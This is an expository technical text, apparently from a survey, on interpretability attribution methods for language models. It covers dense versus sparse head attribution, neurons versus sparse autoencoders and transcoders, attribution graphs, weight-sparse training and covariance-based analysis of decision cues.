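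*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) gives both a dense and a sparse account of the same decisions. The model, Qwen3-14B, reads a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, reasons in writing, and names the codes that apply. It writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each character is a separate choice. Saha Roy calls the choice of the first letter, which indicates a broad clinical area, the chapter decision. A contrastive decision is the choice of the character that separates a code from a similar one named earlier, such as the 9 in N18.9 after the model has mentioned N18.1. The readout is the log-odds of the chosen character against its competitors.

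Saha Roy scored all 1,600 attention heads on 100 reasoning traces. Each head's score was the drop in the readout under mean ablation, measured exactly for the most promising heads and estimated from gradients for the others. Some heads affect letter logits regardless of position. At random positions in the prose, with a random letter as the target, 309 heads appeared to support the letter and 282 to oppose it. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's average score at these positions from its original score.

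After the correction, 429 heads still consistently supported the chapter decision and 546 opposed it, together 61% of all heads. The scores fall off gradually, from 0.91 for the top head to 0.47 for the second, 0.18 for the thirteenth and 0.06 for the fifty-ninth. Among the top 13, the effective number of contributors is 9.6, so no single head dominates.

The same scores can look far more concentrated after a softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them. Saha Roy used a softmax to convert the scores of the top 40 heads into weights for training another model, and the top head received 74% of the weight. Any figure for concentration therefore needs a description of how the researcher turned scores into shares.

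Saha Roy then tested the top-ranked heads as a group. The "destroyed" columns show how much of the readout disappears when mean ablation removes the group. A value above 1 means the model now prefers a different character. The "restored" columns show how much of the decision returns when Saha Roy copies the group's outputs into a run on another patient's summary, where the model had made a different choice. All values are medians.

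| Heads | Chapter: destroyed | Chapter: restored | Contrastive: destroyed | Contrastive: restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Removing forty heads, 2.5% of the total, flips the chapter decision, whereas removing forty random heads reduces the readout by only 4%. The two accounts are compatible because hundreds of heads have small, consistent effects, while a few dozen have effects large enough to decide the outcome. The contrastive decision doesn't flip even when 100 heads are removed, so removing forty isn't enough to flip every decision in the same model.

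Ablation alone isn't enough to confirm a sparse attribution, as the lowest-ranked heads show. Removing the eight heads that most oppose the chapter decision strengthens it by 36%, as expected. But removing the bottom 40 reduces the readout by 89%, and removing the bottom 100 reduces it by 157%, almost as much as removing the top 100. Saha Roy attributes this to heads in the larger sets that have a strong general effect on letters. Copying the bottom heads into another patient's summary doesn't restore the decision, however many are copied, so this test does distinguish them from the top heads.

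A list made for one decision can also leave out a head that matters for another. Head 30.11 ranks second for contrastive decisions, where it attends to earlier mentions of the similar code, but 1,500th for chapter decisions. The complete table shows both ranks, while a list of the top forty heads for the chapter decision would omit the head.

### When a small region contains many components

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, identified a small set of layers rather than heads. They studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They calculated EAP-IG scores, kept the highest and added them up by layer. The totals peaked sharply at layer 24, with a smaller peak at layers 31 to 35, and this pattern held for different cutoffs.

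Exact patching on 71 pairs of prompts gave similar results. The four components with the largest effects were the attention blocks of layers 24 and 21 and the MLPs of layers 35 and 31. The agreement across two methods and two sets of prompts is good evidence that these layers matter.

A layer can have a large total even if none of its parts has a large score. If a layer held 20% of the total in 200 equal parts, each part would hold only 0.1%, and the effective number of contributors would be high even though a chart by layer looked concentrated. The result for layer 24 therefore narrows down where to look, but it isn't comparable with Saha Roy's forty individual heads. The region also isn't specific to this preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could use layers 19 to 31 to predict with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of reasoning had been reliable so far, which is unrelated to choosing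 between rewards.

### Which form to use

Dense attribution is the better choice for studying how a model's computation is spread across its components, because it includes weak and opposing contributors. Saha Roy's 546 opposing heads would not appear in any list of the heads that support a decision. Dense attribution can also reveal redundant contributors if the scores come from DLA or from regression on heavy random ablation, but ablating one component at a time can miss them. However, dense scores don't directly test the combined effect of a group of components, since their sum doesn't reliably predict what happens when we remove the whole group.

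Sparse attribution makes that prediction testable and leaves few enough components to examine by hand. Its main risk is that people may mistake a faithful circuit for a full explanation. A circuit can omit redundant components without losing faithfulness, which a completeness test can detect. Circuits selected for high CPR also leave out components that oppose the output in the full model, and CMD can detect that omission.

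Calculating the dense scores first helps in choosing a size for the sparse set. If the scores drop sharply after a few components, a cutoff there is easy to defend. If they decline gradually, as in Saha Roy's study, any single cutoff is chosen for convenience, and it is better to report faithfulness and completeness for sets of several sizes, along with the same measures for random sets of equal size.

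## How the choice of unit changes what an attribution shows

Whether an attribution looks concentrated depends on the units that receive the scores. If an activation vector is $(3, 3)$ and the readout direction is $(1, 1)$, the readout is 6 and each entry contributes 3. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that one points along $(1, 1)$, the same two vectors become $(3\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(\sqrt2, 0)$, and the first entry contributes all 6. The total is unchanged, but the effective number of contributors falls from 2 to 1.

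The same trick works for any activation. If one axis points along the readout direction, the other axes can't contribute anything, so $(5, -1)$ would also get a single contributor. That contributor is just the readout itself, so it doesn't show how the model arrived at the number. A short list of contributors is therefore not enough to justify a set of units. The units should also stay the same across prompts and tasks and correspond to something the model computes.

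Only some parts of a transformer have natural axes. Apart from some details of normalisation, we could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same model. Neurons are different because the activation function acts on each one separately. For example, the function $\max(0, a)$ turns $(2, -2)$ into $(2, 0)$. If we rotate the axes clockwise by 45 degrees first, apply the function and rotate back, we get $(2, -2)$ instead. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a *privileged basis*.

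### Heads, layers and neurons

Whole heads and layers are the easiest units to use because they require no extra training and their outputs add up exactly to the residual stream. But Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that such large components play many unrelated roles across different texts. A high score for a head or layer on one prompt therefore doesn't identify which role mattered.

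Neurons are much smaller, and their outputs also add up exactly, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, called *superposition*, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. If so, an attribution will be spread over several neurons even when the model uses only one concept.

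We can also split an MLP in two ways, by neuron or by output entry. The first scores the neurons' activations. The second scores the entries of the MLP's output vector, which come after the *down-projection*, the matrix of all the neurons' output weights. Suppose a neuron has activation 2 and output weights $(1, -2, 0.5, 1)$, and the readout direction is $(1, -1, 2, 1)$. The neuron contributes 10. Scoring by output entry splits that 10 into 2, 4, 2 and 2. In a real model the output vector has thousands of entries, and one active neuron writes to almost all of them.

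### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

To deal with superposition, researchers train a second network to find better units. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are the *features*, and their weights are

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

where the function $g$ sets most of the entries to zero. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive entry, a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest, and a JumpReLU SAE keeps those above a separate threshold for each feature. The SAE then multiplies each feature's direction by its weight and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat x$. Training aims for an accurate reconstruction with few active features.

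A readout splits into one term per active feature, a constant for any bias, and a term for the reconstruction error $x - \hat x$. Suppose the activation is $(4, 3)$ and the SAE represents it as 4.5 times a single feature direction, $(0.8, 0.6)$. The reconstruction is $(3.6, 2.7)$ and the error is $(0.4, 0.3)$. For the readout direction $(1, 1)$, the feature contributes 6.3 and the error contributes 0.7. The error has 1% of the activation's squared length but contributes 10% of the readout. A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee that the features account for a particular output.

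An SAE describes the activation at one place in the model, but not how an MLP turns its input into its output. A *transcoder* reads the MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features can take the place of the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

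$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

They trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. Here are the results for the largest transcoder on each:

| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
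| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Errors build up when the transcoder replaces all the MLPs at once. In the 18-layer model, the resulting network's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The test left out easy tokens, which the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence.

### Attribution graphs

To explain a single prediction, Ameisen and colleagues build a version of the model that matches the original exactly on one prompt:

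1. Run the original model and record its attention weights and normalisation scales.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features.
3. At each layer and position, add the reconstruction error back as a constant.
4. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values.

The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own activation functions. An *attribution graph* shows how this version produces the output. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

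$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all the linear routes between the two, including routes through attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input. If one feature has activation 2 and a connection of strength 1.5, another has activation 1 and strength −1, and an error node adds 0.5, the target receives 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. A full graph can have millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. With the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

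For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths to "basketball". One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of several sports. The other starts at "Michael Jordan" and goes through features related to basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features, the answer changed a great deal, but the other group of features changed much less. Chughtai and colleagues found a similar division between relation heads and subject heads, although their units were attention heads rather than features.

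The choice of unit can also change how many steps a computation appears to have. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produce a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. In the graph from the cross-layer transcoder, features in layer 1 replace the whole path. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it may leave out part of the model's real computation. The separate transcoders also show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph can't show.

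Error nodes limit how far back a graph can trace a prediction, since nothing in the graph explains where they come from. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens when the graph used a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% when it used separate transcoders. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

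Adding the errors back guarantees that the replacement model's output matches the original's, so the match isn't evidence that the graph describes the right mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The graphs are a good source of hypotheses, especially about nearby layers, but each hypothesis needs its own test.

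### Explaining where the heads attend

An attribution graph computed with frozen attention weights doesn't show why a head attends to one token rather than another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found it. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model recognised the correct option.

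Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting up the attention scores. Before the softmax, a head's score is the dot product of a query and a key, both of which are linear functions of the residual stream. If SAE features describe the stream at both positions, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^{\mathsf T} W x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j\, \big(u_i^{\mathsf T} W v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

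Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the weights and directions of the features at the query position, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those at the key position, and $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. With 100 active features at each position, the sum has 10,000 terms, which researchers can rank by size.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carry "Sally" forward attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the keys of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. Freezing the attention of the other heads cut the number needed by more than half, which suggests that some of those heads compensate for the intervention when they are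 not frozen.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to tokens that activate a "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature to a wrong option changed the model's choice. But error nodes hid much of how the model decided which option was correct.

Kamath and colleagues also change the units, replacing transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, because the number of possible routes through heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With SAEs at every layer, each edge spans only one layer. But unlike a transcoder, an SAE doesn't replace the MLP, so the steps through MLPs are no longer linear, and the attributions may hold only for very similar prompts. The feature pairs also explain the attention score at only one position, while the attention weight depends on the scores at all other positions too.

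### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

This extra machinery would be unnecessary if ordinary neurons worked equally well. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using a subject–verb agreement task on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The counterfactual prompt replaces "secretaries" with "secretary".

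Arora and colleagues compared neuron activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, as well as SAE features for the last three. For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of prompts to score the units and 40 other pairs to test the circuits. In each case they kept the highest-scoring units and replaced the others of the same type with their averages.

When scored with averaged gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries with similar performance, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed this gap, using one backward pass instead of the ten used for averaging. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, so part of the apparent advantage of SAE features came from the scoring method.

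The choice of unit also affected where the computation seemed to take place. The highest-scoring output entries were mostly in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons came from throughout the model. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons give smaller circuits because they are a privileged basis. Neuron activations also kept their advantage when the scores came from single prompts without counterfactuals. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries. Neurons performed about as well as SAE features in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

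The figure of 200 neurons counts a neuron separately at each token position, and it covers only the MLPs, since the attention heads stay active during the test. The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

Arora and colleagues then looked at questions that take two reasoning steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method found 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that earlier work found by using cross-layer transcoders on a Claude model. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. For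 example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons led the model to name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

### What remains of the case for learned features

On these tasks, a smaller circuit is no longer a good reason to train a dictionary of features. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Even Ameisen and colleagues accept that neurons can replace transcoder features in an attribution graph and still give useful insights.

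The best evidence for preferring transcoders to neurons comes from the same study, where cross-layer transcoders beat neurons by a wide margin on measures of reconstruction and interpretability. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison kept only the neurons with high activations, rather than those with high attribution scores. A neuron with a modest activation can have a large effect if its output weights align well with the readout. But their agreement experiments compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders, so neither study compares transcoders with neurons selected by attribution score, which is the comparison needed to settle the question.

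Defenders of learned features can also argue that a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. In a circuit of 500 neurons for phrases like "The secretaries near the cars", some neurons have clear grammatical roles, such as one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. But the automatic descriptions of others mention the word "Times" or chemical production, which have no obvious connection to grammar. Either the descriptions are poor or the neurons have several roles. Choosing 23 of 257 neurons because they have clear descriptions also makes the circuit look more readable than it is.

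Learned features have a similar problem, because a larger dictionary often splits a concept into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They had to group related features by hand, just as Arora and colleagues grouped neurons. It is still unclear which units give groups that are easier to understand and more consistent across prompts, and circuit size doesn't measure either property.

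### When a small change replaces the features

The SAE's rule for choosing active features can make an attribution graph less reliable. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied what happens to the SAE features at one layer when an intervention removes a single feature at the layer before. The standard graph assumes that the same features stay active. Here is an example of how this can fail in a TopK SAE that keeps two features, when the intervention lowers B's score by 0.2:

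| Feature | Score before | Score after | Weight before | Weight after | Predicted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2.8 | 3 | 0 | 2.8 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |

The scores barely move, but C replaces B, and the standard graph predicts neither jump.

Li tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs on three small Pythia models. The SAEs left 6% to 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Removing one feature changed the set of active features at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When this happened, features that entered or left the set accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in the weights. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where weights rise smoothly from zero, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%.

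Li's *margin graph* adds the predicted change to every feature's score, then selects the top $k$ again. On one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in the predicted weights from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Running the model again was still faster for the numbers of interventions Li timed.

The improved weights still gave worse predictions of the model's output on subject–verb agreement. When some features replace others, the reconstructed activation changes more than the real one does, so the jumps come partly from the SAE's description of the activation rather than from the model's computation. A graph can predict the output correctly but mispredict which features will be active, so researchers need to test the two kinds of prediction separately.

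This also affects comparisons between graphs from SAEs trained with different random seeds. When Li translated a graph from one SAE's features into another's, much of it disappeared if each SAE kept only its own active features. The missing part involved features just below the cutoff, so two graphs can look more different than the computations they describe. Li used TopK and ReLU SAEs, while Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU transcoders. JumpReLU features also jump from zero at a threshold, but the effect could be larger or smaller.

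### Training a model to be sparse

Researchers can also train a model so that its own units give simpler attributions, instead of looking for better units in a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream.

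"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" studies models trained on Python code with most of their weights held at zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, it reports a search for the smallest circuit that could do the task. On average, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Removing a circuit severely damaged the full model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

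One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two neurons and one attention head, with nine connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, the head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to choose the closing mark.

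Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As expected, the full model often failed to close long nested lists correctly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also cause it to close a simple list with two brackets. Predicting new errors like these is stronger evidence for an explanation than reproducing the behaviour that researchers used to find it.

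But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from an existing model and make only its attention sparse. For each pair of positions, a head has a gate that is either open or closed, and a closed gate blocks all information between them. The query and key determine the probability that the gate is open. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to a target:

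| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Open attention links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuits that explained 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer. The circuits in the sparse models had up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. Sparse attention also made attribution graphs easier to interpret, because fewer heads contributed to each edge between features.

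In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) changes the units. An ordinary MLP neuron can have any activation from slightly below zero upwards. In Oskin's "legible" model, a unit combines two values between 0 and 1, $A$ and $B$, as either $A \times B$ ("A and B") or $A \times (1 - B)$ ("A and not B"). If $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 0.1, the results are 0.09 and 0.81. The attention heads use similar values. Training pushes $A$ and $B$ towards 0 or 1 but penalises any that hardly vary between inputs. An optional penalty, called decorrelation, discourages units from being active together.

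Oskin trained models with 125 million parameters and used direct logit attribution to explain why they continue "The cat is much bigger" with "than":

| Model | Effective number of contributors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 1,200 |
| Legible | about 31 |
| Legible, with decorrelation | about 15 |

In the last model, the largest contributions came from a unit that responds to words like "longer" and "more", and from a head that reads "bigger". The legible models predicted text about as well as the ordinary one. However, the contributor counts are for a single predicted token, and each model was trained only once. For predictions that depended mainly on attention, such as the continuation of "They will never", the contributions were spread over hundreds of components even in the legible model.

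### Do the findings transfer to ordinary models?

Two models can perform equally well while computing their answers differently. Oskin's decorrelation penalty hardly changed prediction quality, but it cut the average number of later units that read a given concept from 21 to 1.4. It also raised the number of inputs needed to describe what a unit responds to from about 2 to 15. Oskin considers it plausible that ordinary models share the structure seen in legible ones. But if one penalty can reorganise a circuit this much with so little effect on performance, similar performance is weak evidence for a similar circuit.

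Starting from an ordinary model doesn't remove this problem, because further training can change the mechanism. Draye and colleagues compare two small models that add two-digit numbers. Both get the example right, but the ordinary one spreads information about each digit over all the positions, while the sparse one uses a few clear links. The sparse circuit shows how a model can add, but not how the ordinary model does it. The copying task gives better evidence that findings from a sparse model apply to ordinary ones, since the sparse version of GPT-2 relies on induction heads, which researchers had already found in ordinary models.

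Gao and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. They changed a signal in the sparse model's circuit and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. Changing the signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second task, changing a signal for the kind of line the model was completing made it more likely to end the line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

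These experiments show that the ordinary model responds to the translated signals, which similar performance alone could not show. They don't show that it computes those signals through the same steps as the sparse model does. The ordinary model had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues chose the signals by hand. They had also trained the sparse model to match this ordinary model, so the results provide little evidence about sparse models trained on their own. A more demanding test could use the bracket circuit. If an ordinary model also averages over the preceding text, as that circuit does, it should make the same mistakes on long lists.

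## Reading components that vary together as decision cues

We might learn from an attribution that three heads raise the logit of "Alice", but not which property of the prompt makes them do so. That property is the *decision cue*. In the running example, it might be the repetition of "Bob". Researchers look for cues by comparing many prompts. If some components' contributions rise and fall together, and the readout changes with them, the prompt property that varies with them is a candidate cue. Further tests are needed to show that the model uses this property and not another that tends to accompany it.

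### Splitting the variation in the readout

Let $c_i$ be component $i$'s direct contribution on a given prompt, so that the readout is $R = \sum_i c_i$. The variance of a quantity is its covariance with itself, and the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances. Across a set of prompts, this gives

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Cov}\Big(\sum_i c_i,\ R\Big) = \sum_i \text{Cov}(c_i, R)$$

Each component's share of the variance is its covariance with the readout. The shares add up exactly, even when the contributions are correlated. Here is an example with four components and four prompts:

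| Component | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Covariance with readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Readout | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |

A has the largest mean but explains none of the variance. B, C and D average zero, yet they produce all the differences between prompts. B and C each account for two thirds of the variance, and D accounts for minus one third.

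A still affects which token the model chooses. Without it, the readout would be −1.5 on prompts 3 and 4, and the model would prefer the alternative token. Covariance explains why the readout varies across prompts, but it doesn't explain why the readout is positive.

A component's share also depends on the other components. B's share, 1.5, is the sum of its own variance of 1, its covariance of 1 with C, and its covariance of −0.5 with D. Without C, B's share would be 0.5.

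If a candidate cue is either present or absent in each prompt, we can compare the components' average contributions with and without it. Suppose the cue is present only in prompts 1 and 2. When it is present, the average contribution rises by 2 for both B and C, falls by 1 for D and stays the same for A. These changes add up to the readout's change of 3.

Unrelated components can appear to vary together because each prompt's contributions are divided by its normalisation scale, and a small scale makes both positive and negative contributions larger. Repeating the calculation without this division shows whether the scale is the cause. The decomposition also covers only direct contributions, so the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit would get a small share.

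### Why regression can't choose between B and C

Another approach is to predict the readout from the components with a regression and treat the coefficients as measures of importance. But B and C are identical on every prompt, so the data can't separate them. If we leave out D, the readout is exactly $3 + \beta_B B + \beta_C C$ for any two coefficients that add up to 1.5. A penalty on the coefficients then decides between the solutions:

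| Coefficients of B and C | Lasso penalty (sum of absolute values) | Ridge penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 0 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Lasso's penalty doesn't favor any particular split between B and C, so the result depends on the software or on tiny amounts of noise. Lasso may drop C from the list even though C contributes as much as B. Ridge always produces an even split because of its penalty, so that split isn't evidence about the model. If B and C were activations instead of contributions, ridge would split the credit evenly even if the model didn't use C.

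Randomised ablations avoid the problem because the researcher decides separately whether to remove each component. On prompt 1, removing B lowers the readout from 4.5 to 3.5, and removing both B and C lowers it to 2.5. A regression over many random ablations of this prompt gives B and C a coefficient of 1 each. These coefficients measure each component's effect on that prompt, so finding the cue still requires comparing prompts.

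### What joint variation can mean

Components can vary together for several reasons, which the IOI task illustrates:

- **A shared cue.** The name movers all use the position signal from the S-inhibition heads, so their contributions change together when that position changes.
- **One component feeding another.** The S-inhibition heads vary with the induction heads because they read the induction heads' output.
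- **Redundancy.** Duplicate-token heads and induction heads both locate the earlier "Bob", and a later head might need only one of them.
- **Opposition.** Negative name movers lower the logit that the name movers raise, so the two groups vary in opposite directions.
- **A confounded set of prompts.** Suppose the correct name always comes first. A head that favours the first name will then vary with a head that avoids the repeated name, although these are different cues.

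A strong correlation doesn't show which of these cases applies. The last is a fault in the prompts that no analysis of the components can correct.

### Comparing prompts with and without the cue

Components like A can push more informative ones down a ranking. Chen, Plaat and van Stein encountered this problem with UNPACK, which they introduced in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026). UNPACK starts from the DLA scores and divides each component's score among the earlier components that supplied its input, keeping attention weights and neuron activations at their original values. It repeats this back to the input tokens and needs only one forward pass.

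On 100 IOI prompts, UNPACK recovered the main connections that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. For example, it always found S-inhibition heads among the inputs to the name movers' queries (median rank 1), but only 48% of the time among the inputs to their keys (median rank 10). However, these rankings left out layer 0, whose components receive a lot of credit on every prompt.

To find out which components respond to the task, Chen and colleagues ran the method again on matched three-name prompts and checked how often each component still appeared among the inputs. Known circuit components in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while components outside the circuit dropped by at most 19 points. Components in layer 0 appeared almost as often as before, much as a constant bias would.

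The method separates the two groups less clearly in layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads. Circuit components there dropped by only about 15 points, less than some components outside the circuit did. Constant credit doesn't prove that a component is unnecessary, as A shows. Chen and colleagues couldn't make this comparison for the greater-than task, which has no matched control.

The same comparison works for tokens. In the three-name prompts, the last name before "gave" supplied 23.9% of the positive credit for its own logit, which suggests simple copying. When that name was a repeat, as in the IOI prompts, it supplied only 7.3%, less than the 8.7% that a name in the same position supplied for an unrelated name's logit. The repetition therefore seems to cancel the copying, as expected from the role of the S-inhibition heads.

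### Heads that follow the rules of Sudoku

We can also split contributions by a property that varies naturally within the data. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on solutions to Sudoku puzzles, in which every row, column and 3×3 box must contain each digit once. The model solved 97.5% of the test puzzles. Some of its heads attended mainly to one region of the grid, such as a box or three adjacent columns.

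For one head that attends to three columns, Kniazev and Fijalkow averaged the DLA scores separately for digits already in a column and digits that were not. When a digit was present, the head lowered that digit's logit in every cell of the column and slightly raised it in the other two columns. When the digit was absent, the head raised the digit's logit throughout the column. Heads that attend to rows and boxes showed the same pattern.

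They then replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages and measured the logits of illegal moves, which place a digit where its row, column or box already contains it. If the heads suppress such moves, removing them should raise these logits:

| Head | Region | Change in its region | Change in a control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
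| L6H3 | Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The control regions were of the same type, but the heads didn't specialise in them, so the ablation didn't make every illegal move more likely. This is good evidence that these three heads use the presence of a digit in their region as a cue, although ablating a head also removes anything else it does.

The readout determines whether we notice other cues. In the last MLP, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that detect when a particular cell has only one possible digit. Each raises the logits of all nine digits for that cell almost equally. A readout that compared two digits in the same cell would give these neurons a score of about zero, because they help the model choose the cell rather than the digit. On boards with two such cells, ablating the neurons for one cell lowered the logit of that cell's correct digit by 11.4 and raised the logit of the other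 cell's correct digit by only 0.66.

### Finding groups without a candidate cue

Sometimes we don't know which property to look for. We can then factorise a table of contributions into *modes*, which are sets of components that act together. If we subtract each component's mean in the four-prompt example, a single mode describes everything that remains:

$$\text{mode } (0,\ 1,\ 1,\ -0.5) \quad\text{with loadings}\quad (1,\ 1,\ -1,\ -1)$$

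The mode gives the relative contributions of A, B, C and D, and the loadings give the mode's strength on each prompt. To identify the cue, we would look for what prompts 1 and 2 have in common.

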